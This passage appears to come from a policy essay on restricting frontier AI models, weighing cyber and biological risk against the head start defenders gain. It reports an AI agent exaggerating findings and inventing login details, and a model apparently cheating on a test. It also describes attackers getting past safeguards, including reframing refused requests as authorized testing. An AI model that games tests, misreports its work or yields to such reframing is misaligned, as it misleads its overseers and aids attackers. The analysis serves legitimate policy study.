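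Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to do safety work and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Subscribers could already use the model through Z.ai's service. The hospital in the earlier example takes more than twice that long to install an update, so the delay gave most defenders little chance to prepare. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. Hugging Face later counted about 410,000 downloads in a month and listed 37 compressed versions. Some of those downloads were probably repeats, but nobody can now remove every copy.

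*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that on August 17 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, linked to the launch page and warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape." The article suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat, citing a July test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. But that result is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored much higher than Kimi K3 on the same benchmark in Z.ai's tests. Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, just over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

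In Anthropic's own assessment, published on September 29, Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors, while acknowledging that defenders could benefit too. In the main comparison, the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. By Anthropic's assessment, the first open-weight one took less than three months.

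Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. This is a fair criticism of Z.ai's service, but stronger safeguards would not have solved the problem with the weights. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that retraining a safe open model to comply with harmful requests is surprisingly easy, and that no current method of making a model tamper-resistant withstands every attack.

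According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the lack of serious attacks publicly tied to GLM-5.3 by October 6 weakened the case for banning open models. Lambert reopened the question at the end of October, after a wave of disclosures of critical flaws, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026).

### Newer estimates of the lag

Independent testers have since confirmed that GLM-5.3 was a large improvement, but they disagree about how far behind it was. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks to estimate the lag at six to seven months.

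Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's exploit test, GLM-5.3 nearly equaled Mythos Preview, which preceded it by four months. Open-weight models therefore seem to catch up more slowly at carrying an attack through a network than at writing a single exploit.

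Memorization also makes the lag harder to measure. In a separate Irregular test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs the testers examined. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memorized code too, so memorization could make the measured lag either too short or too long. But a model that does well on familiar code may do worse on a medical device whose code it has never seen.

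The newest result largely answers AISI's July warning. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than earlier ones. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted users in June. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months behind Mythos 5 and about seven months after the April jumps. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held." Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

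*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated on December 3 that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models in general ability and that Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A general lag of about three months is not directly comparable to a cyber lag of about five months because the tests differ.

The gap in ability between closed and open models can widen even if the lag in months stays the same. If the closed models' abilities doubled every 12 months, a six-month lag would leave them 1.4 times as capable as the open ones. If they doubled every four months, the same lag would leave them 2.8 times as capable. Early access would then give a defender a bigger advantage, but still for only six months.

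### Other routes to a capable model

Attackers can gain a model's capabilities even if its developer doesn't release the weights. Someone with a legitimate account can resell access, and an impostor can pass a vetting process. Attackers can also get around the model's safeguards or steal its weights. A competitor can use distillation to copy some of the model's skill from its answers, then publish the resulting model.

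The developer can recover from some of these failures by closing a resold account or strengthening a safeguard once it notices the abuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations by people using Claude. Some attackers are evidently willing to use a monitored model, despite Saxe's point that the logs may expose them. The disrupted cases can't show how many others Anthropic missed. Stolen weights are much worse, because the thief can run them privately for as long as they remain useful.

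Widening tiered access makes leaks more likely. If Anthropic admitted 200,000 users and wrongly approved one in a thousand, 200 attackers would have access. Monitoring would still hinder them, and most would-be attackers would remain without access. Restriction can therefore reduce harm even if some attackers gain access, but its effect shrinks when a free model offers the same capability without monitoring.

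### What a few months can achieve

Critics can reasonably argue that a five-month restriction isn't worth the trouble. Companies need time to apply for access, learn to use the model, check what it finds and ship repairs. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and GLM-5.3's weights were public about 20 weeks later. By early November, maintainers had repaired only 12 percent of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported.

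The earlier example with 1,000 flaws shows when the critics are right. If defenders find and repair each flaw at a monthly rate *d*, a head start of *h* months removes a share 1 − *e*<sup>−*dh*</sup> of the total exposure, no matter how fast attackers work afterward.

| Head start | Fast defenders (*d* = 0.5) | Slow defenders (*d* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 63% | 10% |
| 5 months | 92% | 22% |
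| 10 months | 99% | 39% |

A five-month head start is enough for a fast defender to remove most of the danger from existing flaws. A slow defender removes less of it in ten months than a fast one does in two. The example leaves out new flaws, which make a head start less valuable.

Slow defenders can get more from a short head start if they repair the worst flaws first. Suppose the most dangerous 10 percent of flaws would cause half the harm. Slow defenders repair 22 percent of flaws in five months, so they could repair all the most dangerous ones in that time if they can identify them. This is the best argument for giving early access to the makers of browsers, operating systems and other software that many people depend on. The argument is less convincing when nobody can tell which flaws matter, and Microsoft's poor predictions about the Windows flaws in Anthropic's test suggest that identifying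 them is hard.

A short lag also implies that restrictions should expire. Once a comparable open-weight model is available, the restriction still burdens defenders but no longer keeps much from attackers. A developer could then lift the restriction on the old model and restrict only its successor, giving vetted defenders a head start of a few months each time. Each new model would still start another race to find and repair flaws.

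### Restriction by one company or country

The company with the most capable model can achieve the most by restricting its model even if other companies don't restrict theirs. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, attackers would have had that capability about 20 weeks sooner. Competitors could also have studied the weights and perhaps caught up faster.

A company further behind the leaders can delay attackers less by withholding its model's weights. If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3's weights, attackers might still have had Kimi K3.1 Pro's in November, about two or three months later. That delay could be valuable during a wave of attacks, but Z.ai would have given up customers by withholding the weights. Each company can reason that another will soon publish anyway, and if they all reason this way, the capability spreads sooner than any of them needs it to.

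*Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable models with open weights. If each had an 80 percent chance of withholding a dangerous model and they decided independently, the chance that all seven would withhold it would be only about 21 percent (0.8⁷). But their decisions may not be independent, because the Chinese government could bind all of them with one rule. A few governments might therefore be able to restrict dangerous models by agreement, which a dozen companies can't do through voluntary restraint.

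A country acting alone can stop its own companies from publishing weights, but it can't keep foreign weights from foreign attackers. The United States could ban American companies from using GLM-5.3, but a criminal abroad would still have any copy he had already downloaded. The ban would mainly affect defenders such as Hugging Face, which used the model's predecessor to investigate the break-in it suffered in July.

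Governments have somewhat more influence over the computers that run the models. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary PC, so an attacker without suitable hardware has to rent some or pay a company that hosts the model. A country could require its hosting companies to check customers and look for abuse. These checks would inconvenience poorly funded attackers more than an intelligence agency with its own data center, and foreign hosts might not cooperate.

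## What attackers have done with AI so far

Since late August 2026, attackers have been able to download GLM-5.3, an open-weight model about as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits. The autumn was an early test of predictions made in April. In some of the starkest warnings, collected by Lambert, Anthropic wrote that if such capabilities spread, the fallout "could be severe," and Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI risks, said that if criminals or hostile states got Mythos, "it would be an actual disaster." Saxe, by contrast, expected skilled attackers to gain little and saw no surge in breaches.

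### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation the company had detected in mid-September. The company concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made a few key decisions.

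Anthropic knew that AI was involved because the attackers were using its service. It closed their accounts and warned the targets. Monitoring of a closed model exposed a state espionage operation, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. The campaign took place almost seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the attackers evidently didn't need a model of that class. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or made up login details, and the attackers had to deal with these mistakes. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish technical evidence that would let outsiders check its estimate of Claude's share of the work.

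For a long time, most of the public evidence came from AI companies. Bengio and colleagues relied on these companies' security analyses when they wrote in February 2026 that state-linked groups were using AI in cyber operations. Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, a sample that leaves out anyone it didn't catch. It concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how they organize the AI's work, not in how skilled they are.

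### The autumn of 2026

On September 22, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were releasing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

The following month became known as "Black October." Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, describes one of its most serious episodes, which involved two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites. The flaws, now called PHP2Shell, had existed for about ten years when researchers found them with the help of AI models. On October 21, CISA said it had not seen anyone exploit them. On October 26, it listed them as under attack and gave civilian federal agencies three days to fix affected systems.

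The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that a suspected China-linked attacker had used the flaws the day before to take full control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Three belonged to a US government-affiliated network, where the attacker also stole login credentials. Dream, the Israeli security company that investigated, said the attacker had built its own exploit instead of copying a public one.

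AI may have helped both defenders and attackers here. It helped researchers find flaws that had gone unnoticed for a decade, but when the researchers disclosed those flaws, attackers also learned where to look. Whether the public gained depends partly on whether an attacker would soon have found the flaws anyway.

Many of the other attacks involved ARTEX, a free program that lets a language model carry out much of an intrusion with little human help. A Chinese cybersecurity engineer published it in August as a penetration testing tool, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). The engineer said in October that criminals had abused it, denied responsibility for their crimes and eventually took it down. By then other people had copies, so removing the original did little good, just as removing a model's weights would do little good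 once people had downloaded them.

The best-documented ARTEX campaign began on October 17. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike attributed it to Vapor Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies, and American semiconductor and defense organizations. CrowdStrike confirmed later-stage activity (what an intruder does after getting in) at nine of the more than 200 targets. The true number may be higher, because CrowdStrike may not have been able to see inside the others.

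Criminals used ARTEX too. According to the FBI alert reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), attackers seeking money stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. After another group compromised a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise, someone tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers. The alert does not report how many attempts succeeded.

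Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or under 7 a day. Observers suspect AI in many of these breaches, but the total does not separate them from the rest. It also counts reports rather than attacks, so a single break-in at a provider with 100 business customers could produce many reports.

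The companies that help victims recover were also busier. Reuters surveyed 16 security companies, which reported increases in breaches of 30 to 100 percent (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*). Some had to turn victims away. The Israeli company Sygnia reached its limit on October 29, according to *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Claims Journal, 2026), which carries the Reuters story. These companies have little reason to invent a staff shortage that makes them refuse business, even though they profit from fear of attacks.

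On November 24, the UK's NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the effects ranged from outages to attackers taking over systems. On December 5, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) that campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. Neither agency said how many victims there were.

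### Evidence of AI use

Investigators had different kinds of evidence that AI was involved, and they could not always identify the model.

| Attack or warning | Evidence of AI use | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic's records of its users | Claude (closed) |
| PHP2Shell break-ins | AI tools on the attacker's machines, style of the code | Signs of Claude (closed), DeepSeek and Kimi (open-weight) |
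| Vapor Panda's campaign | Transcripts of the AI agents' work | DeepSeek (open-weight) and an unidentified commercial model |
| Japan's breach reports | Not given for each report | Not given |
| NCSC statement | Incidents involving known AI attack programs | Cheap open models or illegally resold access |
| FBI warning of December 5 | Traces of ARTEX, speed and pattern of activity | Not given |

Transcripts are the strongest evidence because they show what the model did. The PHP2Shell evidence is more ambiguous. The presence of Claude Code on an attacker's machine doesn't show that it wrote the exploit. Dream also pointed to the consistent style of nearly 40 scripts, but a careful programmer can be consistent too. The FBI looks for signs such as unusually fast decisions and quick changes after a failed request, but an ordinary automated tool could sometimes produce the same signs.

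Investigators can struggle to tell how much AI contributed to an attack, even when they have the attacker's own files. *Countering AI with AI* (Chen, 2026) describes 6,360 files that the security company Cisco Talos recovered from a server used by a Chinese-speaking group. Talos found strong signs that AI had created 209 of them, or about 3 percent, and could not be sure about the rest. The files covered more than 650,000 systems that the group had listed as targets or scanned, but Talos found much less evidence of successful break-ins.

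The FBI's November 13 alert suggests that attackers did not have the best models, although its December notice calls AI "super intelligence," which suggests they did. Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX systems the FBI examined, led by DeepSeek's Flash models, which were cheap and capable enough, and would assist attackers. Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, told a conference that many of the groups the company tracks use older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. He described one attacker who gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions and had a way into a healthcare organization in Argentina 90 minutes later.

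Price probably matters a great deal for attacks on this scale. In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. Those tokens would have cost $35,000 at the $25 per million that Anthropic set for Mythos Preview, but only $140 at a hypothetical price of 10 cents per million.

ARTEX may therefore have contributed more to the wave of attacks than any new model did. It appeared in August, the same month as GLM-5.3, so the timing alone doesn't show which had the greater effect. But investigators have mostly named DeepSeek models, and a program that makes an older model more useful can increase attacks without a new release of weights. Withholding Mythos 5 or Astra would not have prevented those attacks.

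Some attackers still chose models on other people's servers. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator who used commercially hosted models against an estimated 62 organizations and reviewed each step. When a model refused, the operator presented the request as authorized testing. It is unclear from the account whether these models were closed, since companies also host open-weight models. Amazon found other groups stealing customers' credentials for AI models, then using that access to look for more.

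### Old weaknesses and new volume

The NCSC said of AI-driven attacks that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also said AI agents are fairly easy to detect because they generate so much activity, though future tools might be quieter.

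This supports the view that many defenders need basic security work more than access to a better model, but it doesn't show that AI has added little harm. The NCSC called the attack programs "an uplift in capability" because they work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run.

A week later, on December 1, the NCSC described a "major step change" in AI's offensive capability. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about attacks on real victims, while the later one responded to AISI's test of the Astra models. Real attackers were mostly using much weaker models, so their attacks are weak evidence of what they could do with Astra.

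More than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to VulnCheck figures in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI and found that the share attackers exploited had stayed near 1.4 percent.

Because the total number of flaws has about doubled while the share exploited has stayed constant, defenders have about twice as many exploited flaws to deal with, even though any given flaw is no more likely to be exploited. In round figures, 1.4 percent of 50,000 flaws is 700, while 1.4 percent of 100,000 is 1,400. If attackers had ignored all the additional flaws, the share would have fallen to 0.7 percent.

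That number is an imperfect measure of harm. A flaw counts once whether attackers use it against one company or 10,000. The share for 2026 may also rise, because attackers have had little time to use flaws that became public in October. A combined total can also hide differences between products, since attackers may be exploiting many more flaws in firewalls and fewer in browsers.

Some separate evidence suggests that attackers are relying more on software flaws. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* cites a report by the telecommunications company Verizon, which found that attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 31 percent of breaches, up from 20 percent a year earlier. But this share could have risen without any increase in the number of such breaches if attackers made less use of stolen passwords.

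### Lambert's prediction

A few weeks before the end of October, Lambert argued that the April warnings had been wrong. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level that supposedly made Mythos Preview so dangerous, but that there was little public evidence of change more than a month after its release. He also claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He expected more incidents, but thought they would be an acceleration of existing trends. He thought that people who warned of unprecedented harm from current open-weight models had made a testable prediction and would probably turn out to be wrong.

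After the wave of attacks and disclosures, Lambert wrote on October 30 that he largely stood by this but was "nervous about it." He admitted that he was not a cybersecurity expert and should have defined "fine." The word might suit people who already expected a turbulent and expensive period of repairs, but would understate the trouble for everyone else. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had described a new era of instability without predicting catastrophe.

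Lambert now distinguishes between technology companies working harder to keep people secure and public infrastructure failing. He thought the chaos had so far been confined to organizations that run large digital products, and he took reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system was working. A month later, Reuters reported that some of those teams had begun turning victims away, which makes that interpretation harder to accept.

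Lambert's argument about April has a gap. By the time GLM-5.3's weights were public, Mozilla and other software makers had spent months repairing flaws that Mythos Preview had found. An attacker with the same model in April would have faced software that still had those flaws. A quiet September could therefore mean either that the danger was never great or that the head start had reduced it.

The warnings of disaster are also hard to test. The autumn attacks harmed many people and organizations, but "disaster" and "severe" are no more exact than "fine." Neither Lambert nor Wiblin had named a number in advance that would have proved him wrong, so if breaches rose by 50 percent, Lambert could call it an acceleration and Wiblin could call it a disaster.

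### Why the record is hard to interpret

Part of the increase may come from better detection. Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 AI-assisted attacks a month and investigators recognize 5 percent of them. If the FBI then publishes signs to look for and the share rises to 20 percent, the recorded count goes from 50 to 200 a month even though the number of attacks hasn't changed.

Counts of AI-assisted attacks miss breaches that go unreported. Some victims never notice an intruder, especially a spy trying to stay hidden, and others keep quiet to protect their reputation. A company that can't find anyone to investigate may never learn whether the attacker used AI. When investigators are at capacity, the number of cases they handle stops rising even if attacks continue to increase.

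Harm can also come long after an attack begins. A thief might steal a ministry's passwords in October and use them in March, or a criminal group might spend months inside a company before demanding a ransom. Official assessments lag behind events too. On November 3, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws found, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks and said it had begun in September. Lambert's first verdict came during that interval.

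Unrelated failures can also be wrongly blamed on AI. In mid-November, while the FBI was warning about ARTEX, outages hit Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several large banks. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reported on November 17 that officials had linked none of these to ARTEX or to any cyberattack. CyberScoop later wrote that some US outages appeared to come partly from widespread patching of flaws found by AI. If so, those outages should be counted as a side effect of rapid patching rather than as harm done by attackers.

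Nobody can observe what would have happened without the restrictions. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers might have done far more damage, or many more defenders might have repaired their systems before October. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma." Acting early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

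### Data that would help

Insurance claims could be a steadier measure of harm than news reports. If claims for cyberattacks rose among the same group of insured companies, the rise would be less likely to reflect greater attention from investigators, because companies that lose money usually have a reason to claim. Insurers would have to publish the figures by company size and industry, since a hospital's experience may differ greatly from a bank's.

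Investigators could record which model an attacker used, how the investigators identified it, and whether it ran on the attacker's own machines. These records would show whether attacks increase after a new open-weight release or mainly after the release of a program such as ARTEX. Developers of closed models could report how many attackers they blocked and how many they discovered only after a break-in. Investigators could also record when a patch became available for each exploited flaw, which would distinguish attacks that faster patching could have stopped from those that used zero-days.

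Project Glasswing provides the closest available comparison with a world without restriction. Anthropic admitted one group of organizations in April and another in June. Researchers could compare how often attackers exploited similar products from the two groups and from makers that never got access. Fewer attacks on the April group's products would suggest that early access helped. But Anthropic did not choose the groups at random, and Apple or Microsoft might have patched their products faster than a small manufacturer even without the model. Researchers would also need each maker's patching record from before April.

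## Why the argument fits biology differently

AI developers also restrict models because they might help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic uses similar classifiers against biological and cyber misuse, but the case for restriction differs between the two fields.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called biology by far the area that worried him most, even though attackers had already used AI for large-scale hacking and he knew of no biological attack that had involved it. He ranked cyberattacks lower because he thought they were much less likely to kill people, and certainly not on the scale of a biological attack. He also thought defenders had at least some hope of keeping up with AI-led cyberattacks if they invested enough, and he was less hopeful about defense in biology.

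Amodei wrote this before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that cyber risks had arrived and biological risks might soon follow, and he wanted the government to be able to block a model's release over either. The two essays are consistent because the danger that arrives first is not necessarily the worse one.

The two fields differ on at least seven points that matter to restriction.

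| Point | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible harm | Long failures of power, water or hospitals | An epidemic that kills millions |
| Repair | Makers can copy a fix in hours, though some equipment stays exposed for years | Someone has to protect or treat each person |
| Defenders' need for the attack skill | Common, to check flaws and test repairs | Mostly limited to some vaccine and drug researchers |
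| Withholding the skill alone | Hard, because it comes from coding ability | Easy to separate from coding, hard to separate from medicine |
| Learning from failure | Seconds to hours | Days to weeks |
| People with a motive | Many, because attacks can pay | Few, though some states are among them |
| Evidence | Real attacks and many tests | Tests and a few laboratory studies |

### Copying a repair and protecting a body

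A software repair is a file, so once Mozilla has written one for Firefox, it can send it to every user within hours. Each additional copy costs almost nothing and works as well as the first, because everyone is running the same program.

Someone must make, deliver and inject each dose of a vaccine, and the body then needs time to respond. At 3 million people a day, vaccinating 300 million would take 100 days, and the disease keeps spreading in the meantime. If the number of infected people doubles every five days, each month of delay multiplies it by 64 (2⁶). Amodei argues that biological agents spread on their own while people have to organize the defenses, and he expects much of the damage to come before any response is possible.

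Some malicious programs also spread by themselves, as WannaCry did in 2017. But the owner of an infected computer can unplug it, erase it and restore any backed-up files, whereas nobody can revive a person who has died.

A head start probably achieves less in biology than in software. Software makers can use five months of early access to remove flaws permanently. Vaccine researchers might use the same time to design a vaccine against one disease, but people would remain just as vulnerable to the others.

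### Which skills a developer can withhold

AI models' hacking skill arose largely from their general ability to write code. A model that can follow what a large program does can often find its flaws, so a developer can't remove the ability to find flaws without damaging the ability to understand programs. Special training can add hacking skill, as it did for GLM-5.3, but a model without that training still has the skill that comes from coding.

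Blocking requests is also imprecise, as Hugging Face found during the July break-in. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes safeguards on the company's public models that block most cyber work, and Anthropic is still trying to reduce mistaken blocks on ordinary secure programming.

Biology is easier than cybersecurity to separate from other subjects. A programmer building a website doesn't need to know how to handle a biological virus, so an AI developer can block the whole subject and still have a useful product. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with nearly all biology questions blocked.

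In biology, harmful requests are hard to tell from medical ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. At first the safeguards also flagged people's questions about their symptoms or lab results. An August update cut the number of biology requests sent to a less capable model by about 85 percent. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to that model, which made Fable 5 unsuitable for professional drug research.

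In the inequality *pA* > *D* + *C*, a restriction on biology therefore mainly raises *C*, because it slows medical research. It adds less to *D*, the protection that defenders lose. A hospital preparing for an epidemic needs masks, beds and treatments, and has no use for the ability to make a pathogen. But a company defending its software may need to try an attack to learn whether a repair works.

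Developers can also vet biologists more easily than they can vet programmers, because a laboratory has an address, safety rules and staff responsible for them, while a volunteer who maintains an image library from home has nothing comparable to inspect. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of trouble for legitimate researchers.

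### Motive and practice

Amodei thinks society has been protected partly because the people able to make a biological weapon rarely want to. They tend to be highly educated, with careers to lose. There have been exceptions, such as the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of the attackers he lists used a contagious agent, because they could not make or obtain one. He fears that AI could give the experts' skill to people who have the motive but not the training.

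Far more people have a motive for cybercrime than for starting an epidemic, because cybercrime can make money and criminals can repeat it. That changes the value of an imperfect restriction. If a safeguard stops 90 percent of 10,000 cybercriminals, the remaining thousand will cause losses that a country can probably bear. But if 25 people want to start an epidemic, and each has a 1 percent chance of succeeding in a given year with AI help, the chance that at least one succeeds is 22 percent a year (1 − 0.99²⁵). A safeguard that stops 90 percent of them reduces this to about 2.5 percent a year, which still adds up to 22 percent over a decade.

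Those figures are invented, and the true number of such people may be close to zero. Amodei considers this the best objection to his argument. A biological attack could infect the attacker and is hard to aim at particular victims, and the months of patient work it requires may be more than most disturbed people can manage. He calls this "very flimsy protection" because the motive has to arise only once. Governments may have the motive too. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs.

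Attackers can also practice much faster on computers than in a laboratory. An attacker usually learns within seconds that an exploit has failed and can try again. If an attack works once in 100 attempts, someone who makes 700 attempts will almost certainly succeed. Those attempts would cost about $830 at the price AISI measured for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A person who can complete one laboratory attempt every two weeks gets 26 tries a year, and at the same odds has a 23 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

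AI might help most with this slow part of biology. Amodei worries less about a model reciting facts than about one guiding an ordinary person through weeks of mistakes, as technical support would. But slow work with physical materials also gives other people a chance to intervene. Amodei supports requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen orders. US federal law does not currently require this, and in an MIT study, 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order containing the sequence of a dangerous virus. A cyberattacker who needs only a laptop and an internet connection does not have to get through this kind of screening.

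### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Skeptics think biology is the weaker case for restriction. According to Amodei, they argued in 2023 that Google already supplied everything a model could, and later that models could explain theory but couldn't help anyone complete the work. The best public test of the second claim is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026).

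The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but their only training was in safety and, before the groups were assigned, in how to use AI models. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

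| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI made no significant difference to the main result. Participants with AI finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

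The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its main result suggests, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. With the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements from the same period suggested models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The trial's results are compatible with a doubling but not with a threefold improvement on a typical task, though Anthropic may have measured different tasks and different people.

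The participants' experience suggests why benchmarks can exaggerate how much a model helps a novice. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that involved choosing DNA fragments, and beginners could not easily spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

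These results apply to models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. A year later, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. A newer model might make fewer of the errors that misled the participants, and novices are getting more used to working with AI. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder.

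### Anthropic's biology thresholds and access rules

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, which it released in June, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

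That conclusion depends largely on experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model and judged what they received. An outside critique, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, notes that these tests of Mythos 5.1 may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. If each expert had an even chance of noticing a dangerous ability, all three would miss it one time in eight. Cyber tests can be much larger, because a computer can check thousands of attempted exploits without an expert reading each one.

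Bengio and colleagues report that several other developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. By then, developers had records of real misuse in cyberattacks, but a company that waited for comparable proof in biology might get it only from an epidemic.

Fable 5.2, the public version of Anthropic's newest model, still has strong biology safeguards. Life scientists and security teams apply for the more permissive version through separate programs, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A drug company can therefore get help with virology without also getting help with exploits.

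### Cases that blur the contrast

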